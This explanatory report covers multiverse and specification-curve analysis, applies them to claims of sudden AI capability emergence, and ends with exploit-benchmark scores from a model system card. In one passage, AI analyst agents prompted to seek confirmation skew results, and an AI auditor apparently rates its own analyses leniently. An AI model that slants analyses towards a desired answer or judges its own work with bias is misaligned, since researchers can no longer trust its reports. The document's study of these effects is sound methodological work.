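METR published an update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

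If growth stays exponential when METR adds longer tasks, the trend is less likely to be a peculiarity of the old suite. But the growth rates before and after the update are harder to compare, because new tasks can change the doubling time by themselves, as they did in January.

Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another test, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A doubling time measured on tasks that a computer can check may therefore not apply to work that requires judgement.

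## How multiverse and specification-curve analysis work

Most reanalyses of METR's data changed one choice at a time. But the effects of different choices can reinforce each other or cancel out, and an analyst can discover this only by varying the choices together. Social scientists developed two closely related methods for this, multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis, because a data set usually allows many defensible analyses, while a paper reports one or a few.

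Short and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicurious* that choices in collecting, processing and analysing data are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory. A researcher can therefore try several analyses and report the one with the clearest result, and every step will look reasonable. Even a researcher who runs a single analysis in good faith does not learn whether another would have given a different answer.

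### How often analysts disagree

*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026) tested how much results depend on the analyst. It took one claim from each of 100 published studies and gave each study's original data to at least five independent analysts. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Effect sizes were much less stable, with only 34% of the new estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% within 0.20.

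In 34 of the 100 studies, every analyst confirmed the claim. If each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five would agree in only about 22% of studies, so the disagreement was concentrated in certain studies. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to match the original result. The analysts could read the original papers, which may have led some to follow the published method and others to depart from it.

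### Running every defensible version

In *Increasing Transparency*, Steegen and colleagues (2016) proposed that one team run all the reasonable analyses, and called this a multiverse analysis. Their example was a pair of surveys on whether women's religious and political views change over the menstrual cycle. In the first survey, of 275 women, the original researchers had found that single women were less religious when fertile, while women in relationships were more religious. The p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) was 0.012.

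Steegen and colleagues reanalysed the survey in three steps:

1. List the choices involved in turning the answers into a data set, with reasonable options for each. They found five choices: which days count as fertile (five options), how to estimate the start of the next period (two), who counts as single (three), whether to exclude women with irregular cycles (three), and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two).
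2. Combine the options. This gives 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 60 contradict themselves, leaving 120.
3. Run the same statistical test on all 120 data sets and report every p-value.

Only 7 of the 120 p-values (6%) were below the usual threshold of 0.05, which is about the share we would expect if there were no effect. The second survey, of 502 women, allowed 210 data sets, and its results were less clear. Between 8% and 57% of them were significant, depending on the attitude.

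A grid of the 210 results showed which choices mattered. For social attitudes, nearly all the results were significant under one definition of "single" and none were under another. The definitions differed because one answer option, "dating or involved with only one partner", could count as single or not. With a clearer question, researchers would not have to make this choice, and the first survey's multiverse would shrink from 120 data sets to 40. Steegen and colleagues call this deflating the multiverse and consider it the right response to a fragile result.

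Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data, stops them from choosing an analysis for its result, but it does not show whether other reasonable analyses would lead to the same conclusion.

### Plotting the results in order

Economists had tried something similar much earlier. In 1983 Edward Leamer proposed running a regression with every combination of control variables, and counting a relationship as robust only if it was significant in all of them. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, extended the idea from control variables to every analytic choice. They published a revised version, *Specification curve analysis*, in 2020. Their method also has three steps:

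1. List the specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not nearly duplicate one another.
2. Run them all and plot the results in order of size, with the choices behind each result shown below it.
3. Test whether the results as a whole are compatible with there being no effect.

"Specification curve analysis" applies the method to a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. The analysis used two measures of how feminine a name is, two regression models, two scales for storm damage, six versions of the prediction and three sets of control variables, which makes 144 combinations. Different rules for leaving out extreme storms brought the total to 1,728.

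In the 2015 version, the estimates range from 1 fewer death to 12 more deaths for a feminine name. Of the 1,728 results, 1,704 have the predicted sign but only 37 are statistically significant.

The upper part of a specification curve has one dot per specification, ordered from the lowest estimate to the highest. The lower part has a row for each option, with a mark under every estimate that used it. Marks bunched at one end show that an option is associated with low or high estimates, and an even spread shows that it makes little difference. In the hurricane plot, an estimate below zero required an unusual combination of options. Four published critiques had disputed the original analysis: two over its treatment of extreme storms, one over a missing interaction between storm intensity and damage, and one over using damage as a predictor at all. The plot showed that almost any change to an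 arbitrary choice made the original result non-significant, so there was no need to decide who was right.

The table below shows a small specification curve for an imaginary study of whether tutoring raises test scores. The analyst makes three choices, each with two options.

| Estimated gain (points) | Irregular attenders | Test | Adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | included | national | yes |
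| 2 | included | national | no |
| 2 | included | tutors' own | yes |
| 3 | included | tutors' own | no |
| 3 | left out | national | yes |
| 4 | left out | national | no |
| 8 | left out | tutors' own | yes |
| 9 | left out | tutors' own | no |

All eight estimates are positive, but they range from 1 to 9 points. The four highest leave out irregular attenders, and the top two also use the tutors' own test. Estimates with and without the age adjustment alternate down the column, so the adjustment hardly matters.

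### How much each choice contributes

An analyst can put numbers on these patterns by dividing up the variance of the results. The share that belongs to one choice is called η² (eta squared):

η² = sum over options of n · (option's mean − overall mean)² / sum over specifications of (result − overall mean)²

Here n is the number of specifications that use the option. In the tutoring example, the overall mean is 4 and the denominator is 60. Results average 6 points without the irregular attenders and 2 points with them. The numerator for that choice is therefore 4 × 2² + 4 × 2² = 32, and the choice's share is 53%. The same calculation gives 30% for the test and 3% for the age adjustment.

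The remaining 13% is an interaction, meaning the effect of one choice depends on another. Using the tutors' own test adds 5 points when irregular attenders are left out, but only 1 point when they are included. An analyst who changed one choice at a time would miss this.

These shares depend on which options the analyst listed, so adding an extreme option to any choice would raise that choice's share. Interactions also become hard to see in a plot when there are many choices. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, found that readers can barely connect estimates to choices even with 144 hurricane specifications. They propose drawing a decision tree instead and pruning it until only the most influential choices remain.

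### Testing all the specifications together

Specifications reuse the same data, so their results are not independent. Suppose an analyst tests 100 specifications at the 5% level and there is no real effect. If the specifications were independent, 11 or more would be significant only about 1% of the time. If they were copies of each other, all 100 would be significant 5% of the time. Real multiverses are somewhere in between, so there is no standard formula for how many significant results are too many to be chance.

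Simonsohn and colleagues solve this by resampling. They shuffle the hurricanes' names at random, which breaks any link between names and deaths but leaves everything else unchanged, then run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data. They do this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled data sets whose results are at least as extreme as the real ones. At least 37 significant results appeared in 425 of the 500, so p = 425/500 = 0.85, and the 37 significant results in the real data are no evidence of an effect.

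The researchers also applied the test to an experiment in which employers received fictitious job applications with randomly assigned names. The table gives the p-values from the 2015 version for three ways of summarizing a curve.

| Claim | Results with predicted sign | Of these, significant | p (median effect) | p (share with predicted sign) | p (share significant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine hurricane names cause more deaths | 1,704 of 1,728 | 37 | 0.459 | 0.156 | 0.850 |
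| Distinctively Black names get fewer calls from employers | 90 of 90 | 85 | below 0.002 | 0.125 | below 0.002 |
| Applicants with these names gain less from a better CV | 79 of 90 | 13 | 0.030 | 0.130 | 0.162 |

Nearly 99% of the hurricane estimates have the predicted sign, but the specifications are so similar that shuffled data produce a majority at least that large about one time in six. The estimates for calls from employers all have the same sign, yet the same test gives a p-value of 0.125. For the last claim, the conclusion depends on which summary statistic the joint test uses, so choosing that statistic is another analytic choice.

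The joint test can be reliable even when the individual analyses are not. The 2020 supplement describes a simulation in which five regressions each found a non-existent effect more than 40% of the time, because the data violated their assumptions. The joint test, which used a resampling method suited to data without random assignment, gave a false positive only about 5% of the time.

Shuffling requires that any case could have received any value. This is doubtful for the hurricanes, because all names before 1979 were of one gender, so a storm from 1960 could not have received a name of the other. Shuffling names only among storms from the same period would be safer.

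### When specifications are not equally good

A count such as "37 of 1,728" weights every specification equally, which can be badly misleading if some are poor. Linde, Sun and Chan describe a multiverse analysis with 3.6 billion specifications, in which researchers concluded from the share of significant results that findings in political science are fragile. A critic replied that many specifications violated the assumptions of regression analysis, and found more stable results after removing most of the unjustified ones.

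How often a result appears depends on which options the analyst listed, and the specifications are not a random sample from a population of correct ones. So even if most specifications give an effect of about 2 points, that is not necessarily the most probable answer. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, therefore do not treat the frequencies of results as probabilities. They also require every specification to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones, since results may otherwise differ because the question has changed.

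Del Giudice and Gangestad turned this requirement into a rule in 2021. As Jessica Hullman (2026) explains in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, their rule is that a multiverse should combine only analyses that nobody has a reason to prefer in advance. Analyses are equivalent in this sense if they measure the concept equally well, estimate the same effect and rest on the same causal assumptions.

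The tutoring example breaks this rule twice. Leaving out pupils who attend irregularly changes the question from what happens when a school offers tutoring to what happens when pupils attend regularly. The tutors' own test may favour material they practised with their pupils. If the school assigned tutoring at random, only the age adjustment is close to an equivalent choice. An analyst who wants to know how offering tutoring affects national test scores then has two relevant results, 1 and 2 points, instead of a range from 1 to 9.

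The same problem affects comparisons between analysts. In one project, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* reports that a later reanalysis identified four interpretations of the research question and attributed the varying results to the question's lack of clarity.

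Sometimes researchers cannot tell whether two options are equivalent. For example, whether to control for a variable may depend on what causes what, which they may not know. Hullman points out that there is only one true process, so pooling models with different control variables may not give an interpretable result. It is better to report each model's results separately and state the assumptions behind them. The grid that Steegen and colleagues used lets readers find the results for the options they trust. For the second survey, it shows little evidence of an effect on religiosity under one definition of the fertile days, but mostly significant results under another.

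### The list is also a choice

Whoever writes the list of specifications can influence the outcome. If 5 of 10 specifications are significant, adding three near-copies of each non-significant one cuts the significant share from 50% to 20% (5 of 25). The rule against duplicates is meant to prevent this. The joint test also limits the distortion because it runs the shuffled data through the same padded list, which keeps the false-alarm rate about the same. But padding the list with analyses too weak to detect an effect makes the test more likely to miss a real one.

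Omissions also matter and are harder to spot. Simonsohn and colleagues left tropical storms out of their hurricane analysis because few studies can add data so easily, though they write that including the storms would have been sensible and would have more than doubled the sample.

Even a careful list of analytic choices may miss what drives the results. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams used the same survey data, but their estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects. The researchers recorded each team's choices in detail, but those choices explained very little of the variation in the estimates.

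Researchers have suggested several safeguards:

- Take the options from earlier studies. Steegen and colleagues did this where they could, using definitions that the original researchers had published elsewhere.
- Preregister the list. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend this especially when computing costs force researchers to run only the most important combinations.
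- Ask other experts for options, as *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes.

None of these makes the list objective, and Simonsohn and colleagues do not think an objective list is possible or desirable. They argue that a biased selection is harder to hide in a family of analyses than in a single one. A reader can at least see which options are on the list and ask for others.

### Errors that all specifications share

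A multiverse cannot reveal an error that affects every specification in the same way. Each estimate can be written as

estimate = true effect + shared error + effect of the analyst's choices

and the spread of the curve reflects only the last term. Suppose the tutored pupils took both tests in a quieter room, which added 2 points to their scores. All eight estimates would be 2 points too high, and the curve would have exactly the same shape.

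The joint test would not detect this error either. Shuffling the labels "tutored" and "not tutored" also breaks the link between tutoring and the quiet room, so the real results would stand out from the shuffled ones and look like evidence that tutoring works. Only better data can fix it. A narrow curve means the result does not depend much on the listed choices, but the result may still be wrong.

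### What a multiverse is for

Hullman distinguishes three uses of a multiverse. The first is criticism, where it shows that a published result could easily have been different. Even analyses that estimate different quantities may belong in it, because they expose how vague the original question was. The second is persuasion, where it can show that a result survives every objection, but only if the sceptics accept the list of analyses. The third is inference, or answering a question from the data, which is the most demanding use because all the analyses must estimate the same quantity.

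Hullman sees no reason to expect researchers to agree on a whole multiverse more easily than on one analysis, and warns against using the method to avoid hard theoretical decisions. These objections are compatible with the aims of Steegen and colleagues, who wanted transparency and did not set a threshold for calling a result robust. They are a more serious problem for the joint test, because its p-value is hard to interpret if the specifications answer different questions.

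### Multiverses in machine learning

In machine learning, researchers can vary the experiment as well as the analysis by retraining a model with different settings. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022), Bell, Kampman and colleagues did this for a dispute about optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training. One group had found that an older method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, beat the popular Adam. Others had found that SGD's advantage disappeared when they also tuned a minor Adam setting called ε.

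Bell and colleagues sampled 96 combinations of ε and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. They predicted results for untried settings with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They chose new settings to reduce the total uncertainty, whereas ordinary tuning is meant to find the best score. SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates, but Adam did better at the lowest ones and possibly at the highest. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the difference between the two optimizers, and ε for almost none. A comparison at a single learning rate could therefore have favoured either.

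Their second case was a reported drop in test accuracy when networks train on larger batches of examples. They varied batch size, learning rate, network type and data set. On two of the three data sets, accuracy held up as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed, but the evidence was weak, since the results were only 1.7 times as likely under a model with an interaction between batch size and learning rate as under one without. More than half of the 224 training runs also failed or did not fit their training data well enough to count.

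How researchers evaluate a finished model can matter as much as how they train it. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) studied models that predict who has public health insurance in the United States. Nine design choices gave 61,440 possible combinations. In a separate analysis, they varied three evaluation choices, including whom to test the model on and how to group those people, which gave 28 ways to score the same model. The model's fairness score could vary widely across these, so a developer could make a discriminatory model look fair without changing it.

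Writing prompts involves further choices. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026) studied language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the system instructions, the number of worked examples and the temperature (how random the output is). The full multiverse had 2,592 combinations, and they used 600 specifications on three questions from a 2024 US election survey.

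The difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans had the same direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third. On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16% of the variance and the choice of model 6.5%, while on the other two questions the choice of model mattered most. A robustness check can also miss an error. Nearly all the specifications gave the same direction, but comparison with real respondents showed that the gap between the simulated parties was 1.7 to 2.2 times too large on the well-posed questions.

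Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves on four capability measures was a step towards applying the same approach to AI progress.

### AI systems as analysts

Studies with many human analysts take months or years to organise. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used AI agents instead. Each agent received a data set, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then chose its own variables and statistical model, wrote the code and reported a conclusion. The study used four language models and three data sets: the football referees, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running US election survey.

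They also gave the agents five personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. The other two told the agent to look for supporting results, and the stronger one openly encouraged it to keep trying analyses until one supported the hypothesis. A separate AI auditor checked the 4,946 runs for faults such as invented results or a wrong target quantity, and 3,303 passed.

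Results still varied widely among the runs that passed, and on the election survey even the direction of the effect varied. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical persona and the one most eager for confirmation, depending on the data set. Most of this shift came from the instructions to seek support, since calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Results also varied between language models with the same persona.

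The auditor rejected more than half of the runs with confirmation-seeking personas, compared with just over a fifth of the others, but this did not remove the bias. Each surviving analysis could be defensible while the collection still leaned towards the answer the analysts had been prompted to find. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts and had its own analyses rejected least often, so its judgements may not have been neutral.

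AI analysts partly solve the problem of listing the choices, because they may make some that no one thought to include. But the results now depend on the prompt and model. Bertran and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis report the range of results and disclose the prompts. They also suggest giving a published method description to many AI analysts and measuring how far their results diverge, which would show how much the description leaves unspecified.

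## A specification curve for an emergence claim, worked through

This example reuses the six imaginary models whose per-token accuracy rises in nearly even steps from 0.40 to 0.95. Because the models are imaginary, the results below only illustrate the method. The claim to test is that the ability to write a correct 20-token answer appears suddenly in the largest models.

### Eight specifications

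Suppose an analyst faces three choices with two options each:

- Metric: per-token accuracy, or exact match on the whole answer.
- Models: all six, or only the second, fourth and sixth, as if the developer had trained fewer sizes.
- Test size: unlimited items, or 100 items with the expected number of successes rounded to a whole number.

This gives eight specifications. The table orders them by emergence score, which is the range of scores divided by a typical step between neighbouring models. It also gives a second outcome, a forecast for the sixth model from a straight line fitted to the models up to the fourth, spaced evenly on the horizontal axis.

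| Metric | Models | Items | Emergence score | Forecast for sixth model | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | three | 100 | 1.4 | 0% | 36% |
| Exact match | three | unlimited | 1.4 | 0.5% | 35.8% |
| Per-token accuracy | three | 100 | 2.0 | 98.0% | 95% |
| Per-token accuracy | three | unlimited | 2.0 | 98.0% | 95% |
| Per-token accuracy | six | 100 | 4.6 | 96.4% | 95% |
| Per-token accuracy | six | unlimited | 4.6 | 96.4% | 95% |
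| Exact match | six | unlimited | 152 | 0.3% | 35.8% |
| Exact match | six | 100 | undefined | 0% | 36% |

With six models and unlimited items, switching from per-token accuracy to exact match raises the emergence score from 4.6 to 152, a factor of 33, so the metric seems to create the jump. With three models, the same switch multiplies the score by 0.7, so exact match looks slightly less abrupt than per-token accuracy.

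An analyst who changed one choice at a time could easily miss the emergence score of 152, which appears only when both the metric and the set of models change. With per-token accuracy, three models and unlimited items, the score is 2.0. Changing only the metric gives 1.4, changing only the models gives 4.6, and changing only the test size leaves the score at 2.0. Across the four specifications with unlimited items, the metric accounts for 32% of the variance in the score, the set of models for 35% and their interaction for 33%.

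Test size matters only for exact match on 100 items. There the six models score 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 and 36%, so the median step is zero and the emergence score is undefined. On a real test, the result would also depend on luck. The fourth model has a 22% chance of getting at least one of the 100 items right. If it got exactly one right and the other models scored as expected, the emergence score would be 36.

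### A statistic that ranks jumps backwards

The reversal with three models comes from the emergence score itself. If scores rise by a and then by b, the formula becomes

emergence score = (a + b) / √((a² + b²)/2)

This equals 2 when the two steps are the same size and falls towards √2, or about 1.41, as one step's share of the rise approaches 100%. With three models and rising scores, a perfect jump therefore gets the lowest possible emergence score and a perfectly even rise gets the highest. Running more specifications doesn't fix this, because they all use the same faulty formula.

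Other simple rules have similar problems. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) predicted that scores for emotional calibration would rise smoothly from smaller to larger models. It rejected the prediction in all four model families it tested, because the gaps between neighbouring models exceeded a threshold. But a family with few models has large gaps even when growth is steady. In the three-model set above, per-token accuracy rises almost evenly, in steps of 24 and 21 points.

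Howe at first dated an ability's arrival to the point where a training run reached half its own maximum performance. A single outlier late in training distorted the date for one of the Pythia suites, so Howe switched to a fixed level of performance.

An analyst can find such faults before looking at real results by testing the statistic on simulated data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) did this for two measures of how far a model's behaviour had shifted from what its developers intended. The share of answers classed as misaligned was fragile, while the shift in the average alignment score was unbiased and had accurate confidence intervals, so the researchers made that shift their main outcome.

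### Forecast error

Sharpness and unpredictability need separate outcome measures. The obvious measure of unpredictability is the error in extrapolating from the smaller models to the largest, since Wei and colleagues wrote that simple extrapolation cannot predict emergent abilities.

In the example, forecast error works much better than the emergence score because it can be calculated in all eight specifications. The forecast misses per-token accuracy by 1.4 to 3 points and exact match by 35 to 36 points, whichever models and test size the analyst uses. With this measure, the choice of metric accounts for more than 99% of the variance across specifications.

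The forecast still depends on which curve the analyst extends. With unlimited items, a straight line through the log-odds of the first four exact-match scores puts the sixth model at 92%, 56 points too high. Forecasting per-token accuracy first and raising it to the 20th power gives 48%, 12 points too high. The forecasting rule therefore also belongs in the multiverse. Some combinations are impossible, such as fitting the log-odds line on the 100-item test, where the first four scores are all zero and so have no finite log-odds.

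*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of check on a large scale. It sorts 1,270 capability curves, most with 14 models, into types such as levelling off or still rising. It tests how well the chosen curves predict by refitting each one without the most capable model and then predicting that model's result. It also repeats the sorting 2,000 times, each time redrawing every point at random from within its measurement error and refitting the curve. An analyst of emergence could use the same redrawing to report how often a curve counts as a jump, instead of a single yes or no.

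Analysts should also report how far ahead a forecast predicts, because predicting the sixth model from the fifth is easier than predicting it from the fourth. Howe found that a rule based on training loss ranked the 30 runs by when they gained the ability as well as the early component did. But the loss rule typically gave 50 steps of warning, while the component gave 975, so the loss rule was mostly detecting the change as it happened.

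### Broken curves and smooth ones

An analyst can measure sharpness by fitting a smooth curve and a curve with a break, then calculating how much the break improves the fit. The result depends heavily on the choice of smooth curve. The next table shows this for the exact-match scores of all six models with unlimited items. In the table, x is the model's position in the series, and a and b are fitted numbers.

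| Curve | Fitted numbers | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 9.0 points |
| Smooth curve, (a + b·x)^20 | 2 | about 0.1 points |
| Two straight lines that meet at a bend | 4 | 0.05 points |

The broken line looks decisively better than the straight line, but it beats the smooth curve by less than a tenth of a point, which is too little for any ordinary test to detect. The broken line also has four fitted numbers, so it can only fail to fit when there are at least five models. A comparison using three models is worthless because the broken line always fits them perfectly.

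A good fit to known data is weak evidence in any case. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models that make predictions from tables, selected the best models on some datasets and scored them on a held-out one. The difference between the two scores fell below the scaling law's fitting error once the selection used 8 datasets with a loss-based metric, or 20 with a ranking-based metric. The paper concludes that a low fitting error alone does not make a scaling law reliable.

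### What smooth growth would produce

The joint test for a specification curve needs artificial data with no effect, which the hurricane analysis produced by shuffling names. Shuffling the sizes of the models would only test whether size matters at all, which nobody disputes. The sceptic's position on emergence is that models improve smoothly and the scoring does the rest, so that is what the analyst should simulate:

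1. Fit a smooth curve to an underlying quantity such as per-token accuracy. The power law for loss that Schaeffer and colleagues used is one option.
2. Generate artificial answers for each model from this curve, with the same number of items and the same answer lengths as the real test. If there are several seeds, add the variation between them.
3. Score the artificial answers under every specification, exactly as for the real ones.
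4. Recalculate the outcome, including any fitted curves, and repeat many times to get a p-value.

The refitting in the last step matters because a curve fitted to a dataset lies closer to it than a curve fixed beforehand. *Self-similarity of mobility networks* (2026), a study of how people travel, uses this procedure to test whether its data follow a power law, re-estimating the exponent for each artificial dataset before measuring the largest deviation.

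In the six-model example, if per-token accuracy followed a straight line through the measured values, raising it to the 20th power would give an emergence score of about 220. The observed score of 152 is lower, so it is not evidence of anything beyond smooth growth and strict scoring. On a 100-item test, smooth growth would leave the score undefined about four times in five. Smooth growth would also produce a forecast error of 44 points for exact match, so an error of 36 points is not surprising either.

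The test must also be able to detect a jump when there is one. Suppose the per-token accuracies were 0.40, 0.42, 0.44, 0.46, 0.48 and then 0.95. The forecast for the sixth model would miss per-token accuracy by 45 points instead of 1.4. On 100 items, the exact-match scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 36%, where before they were 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 and 36%, and the forecast misses by 36 points in both cases. An analyst who had only these exact-match scores and this forecast error could not tell a jump in the underlying skill from steady growth.

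The test can reject only the particular smooth curve the analyst chose, and a sceptic may propose another. A curve fitted to all the models will absorb part of any real jump, so it is safer to fit it to the smaller ones. An analyst who has saved the probability of every token can multiply those probabilities within each question, which avoids assuming that all questions are equally hard.

### Separate curves for separate questions

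Per-token accuracy and exact match are different quantities, so the eight specifications belong on two curves of four. A statement such as "half of the specifications show a jump" would mix answers to two questions. The first curve shows that per-token accuracy was easy to forecast, and the second shows that extending a straight line through the early exact-match scores would not have forecast the later ones.

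The 100-item test measures the same thing as the unlimited one but less precisely, so the two aren't equal alternatives either. The short test belongs in the multiverse if the published claim relied on one and the analyst wants to show how fragile that claim was. To find out what the models can do, the analyst should use the unlimited test.

*AI Cartography* (2026) makes a similar argument about benchmarks in general. It separates a general ability, which improves strongly with model size, from abilities specific to single benchmarks, some of which hardly improve. It recommends publishing a curve for the general ability and one for each benchmark showing what the general ability doesn't explain, because a predictable average can still mislead about a particular capability.

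### The closest published analysis

No published study appears to have run a full multiverse analysis on a claim of sudden emergence. The closest is *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026), which reanalysed published training curves for four models from three families to examine the order in which models learn tasks. An earlier study had suggested that models follow a shared curriculum, learning simple skills before the tasks that combine them.

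Wang measured how often two models learned a pair of tasks in the same order. The order should match more often when one task is a component of the other. Wang used seven measures of when a model learned a task, five based on accuracy thresholds and two that need no threshold, and applied each to two lists of tasks, for 14 results. In 12 of them, the order matched more often for related tasks, though usually by an amount that could be due to chance. It matched less often in the other two, which both used the largest single rise between checkpoints.

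Of the seven measures, that one comes closest to measuring suddenness, and it was also the least stable. Leaving out one of the four models changed its result on the main task list from −0.068 to +0.022. The other threshold-free measure, the area under the training curve, stayed positive whichever model Wang removed. Wang ran some of these checks separately instead of combining them all.

Many papers only check analytic choices separately. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far the models in academic studies lag behind the best available, states that its sensitivity analyses are not a specification curve because it did not test every combination. For other claims about AI, every combination can be tested. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number mentioned earlier. Results across its 2,430 configurations ranged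 from a reverse effect to one stronger than is typical in people.

### A procedure for real models

An analyst with real data could proceed as follows:

1. State the claim as a quantity, such as exact match on four-digit addition, and decide whether the dispute is about sharpness, unpredictability or both.
2. Choose the outcome statistic and test it on simulated smooth growth and on a planted jump.
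3. List the specifications and register them in advance. Liu and colleagues prescribe no universal test for emergence, but they want researchers to fix the statistic, the thresholds, the null model, the unit of resampling, the rejection rule and any correction for multiple tests.
4. Rescore saved outputs under every combination, with a separate curve for each quantity.
5. Run the smooth-growth simulation through the same combinations.
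6. Spend money on new model runs only for the choices that could still change the answer.

Listing the options takes a lot of work, and one analyst will overlook some. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) used AI agents to map the options for testing whether immigration reduces support for welfare. Analyses based on the number of immigrants living in a country mostly reached negative conclusions, while those based on new arrivals tended to reach positive ones. But agents with opposing personas did not choose between such options at random, so the analyst still has to review the list. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) drew specification curves for ten published papers and marked the three choices that most often overturned each result, which are the ones to examine first.

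The main curve can stay small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tests how the software around a model affects its safety scores, planned 29 kinds of choice but limited its main curve to 18 specifications and reported another 384 as exploratory.

The costs depend on what the analyst has saved:

| Choice to vary | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Exact match or edit distance, pass mark, shorter tests, fewer models, horizontal axis, pooling of tasks | Saved answers |
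| Per-token accuracy, loss, Brier score | Saved probabilities, or one more pass through each model |
| Prompts, extra test items, repeated attempts | New answers from existing models |
| Missing model sizes, seeds, training data | New training runs |

The first row takes almost no compute. Wang's main reanalysis, which used published training curves, runs on a laptop in minutes. The third row still takes little compute for short answers, since five prompts, six models and 1,000 questions make 30,000 answers. It takes far more when each attempt is a task that occupies an agent for hours.

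*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* used a binary search to find the checkpoint in a training run where an ability appeared. The researchers tested the middle checkpoint, then the middle of the half where the ability must have appeared, and kept halving until they found it. This takes about eight tests per run instead of 154. It works only if a model never loses an ability it has gained. The researchers checked that this held for their tasks, but Howe found a small Pythia model that partly lost its ability to continue repeated sequences late in training.

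Training runs take most of the compute. Suppose there are six models, each three times the size of the one before and trained on three times as much text, so that each run takes nine times the compute of the previous one. Running nine extra seeds for each of the five smaller models would take about 1.1 times as much compute as the largest run, while nine extra seeds for the largest model would take nine times as much. It is therefore better to repeat the smaller models first, although this cannot show how much luck affected the largest. The analyst can also train only a sample of the combinations, as Bell and colleagues did, and stop once the evidence for or against an interaction is conclusive.

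Outsiders often cannot do even the part that takes little compute. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 19 came with analysis code, and only 17 provided their models' scores or checkpoints.

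## What dangerous-capability reports show and whether multiverse analysis should be standard

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports two measures of performance on ExploitBench, a hacking test, and only one shows a sudden rise. In the test, a model tries to build an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) for each of 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A grading program checks 16 steps, from causing a crash to taking full control. Opus 4.8 completed an average of 5.56 steps per attempt, and Opus 5 completed 10.14, 1.8 times as many. The number of complete exploits rose from 2 to 99, or about 50-fold.

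Anthropic ran the test in two conditions: one in which the model made a single uninterrupted attempt, and one in which the test software told the model to keep trying if it stopped early. The step averages come only from the second condition, while the exploit counts combine both. If each condition had five attempts per flaw, the exploit counts are out of 410, which gives success rates of 0.5% and 24%. This difference in coverage hardly matters here, because Opus 5 averaged 9.62 steps even without the extra prompting.

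### Where the jump appears

The same card includes four other hacking tests. On one of them, ExploitGym, Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 and came close to Mythos 5 when attempts were limited to two hours. The table covers ExploitBench and the other three tests. It lists the models in order of score, although Mythos 5 was released before Opus 5.

| Test and score | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
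|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average steps out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147, at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147, complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

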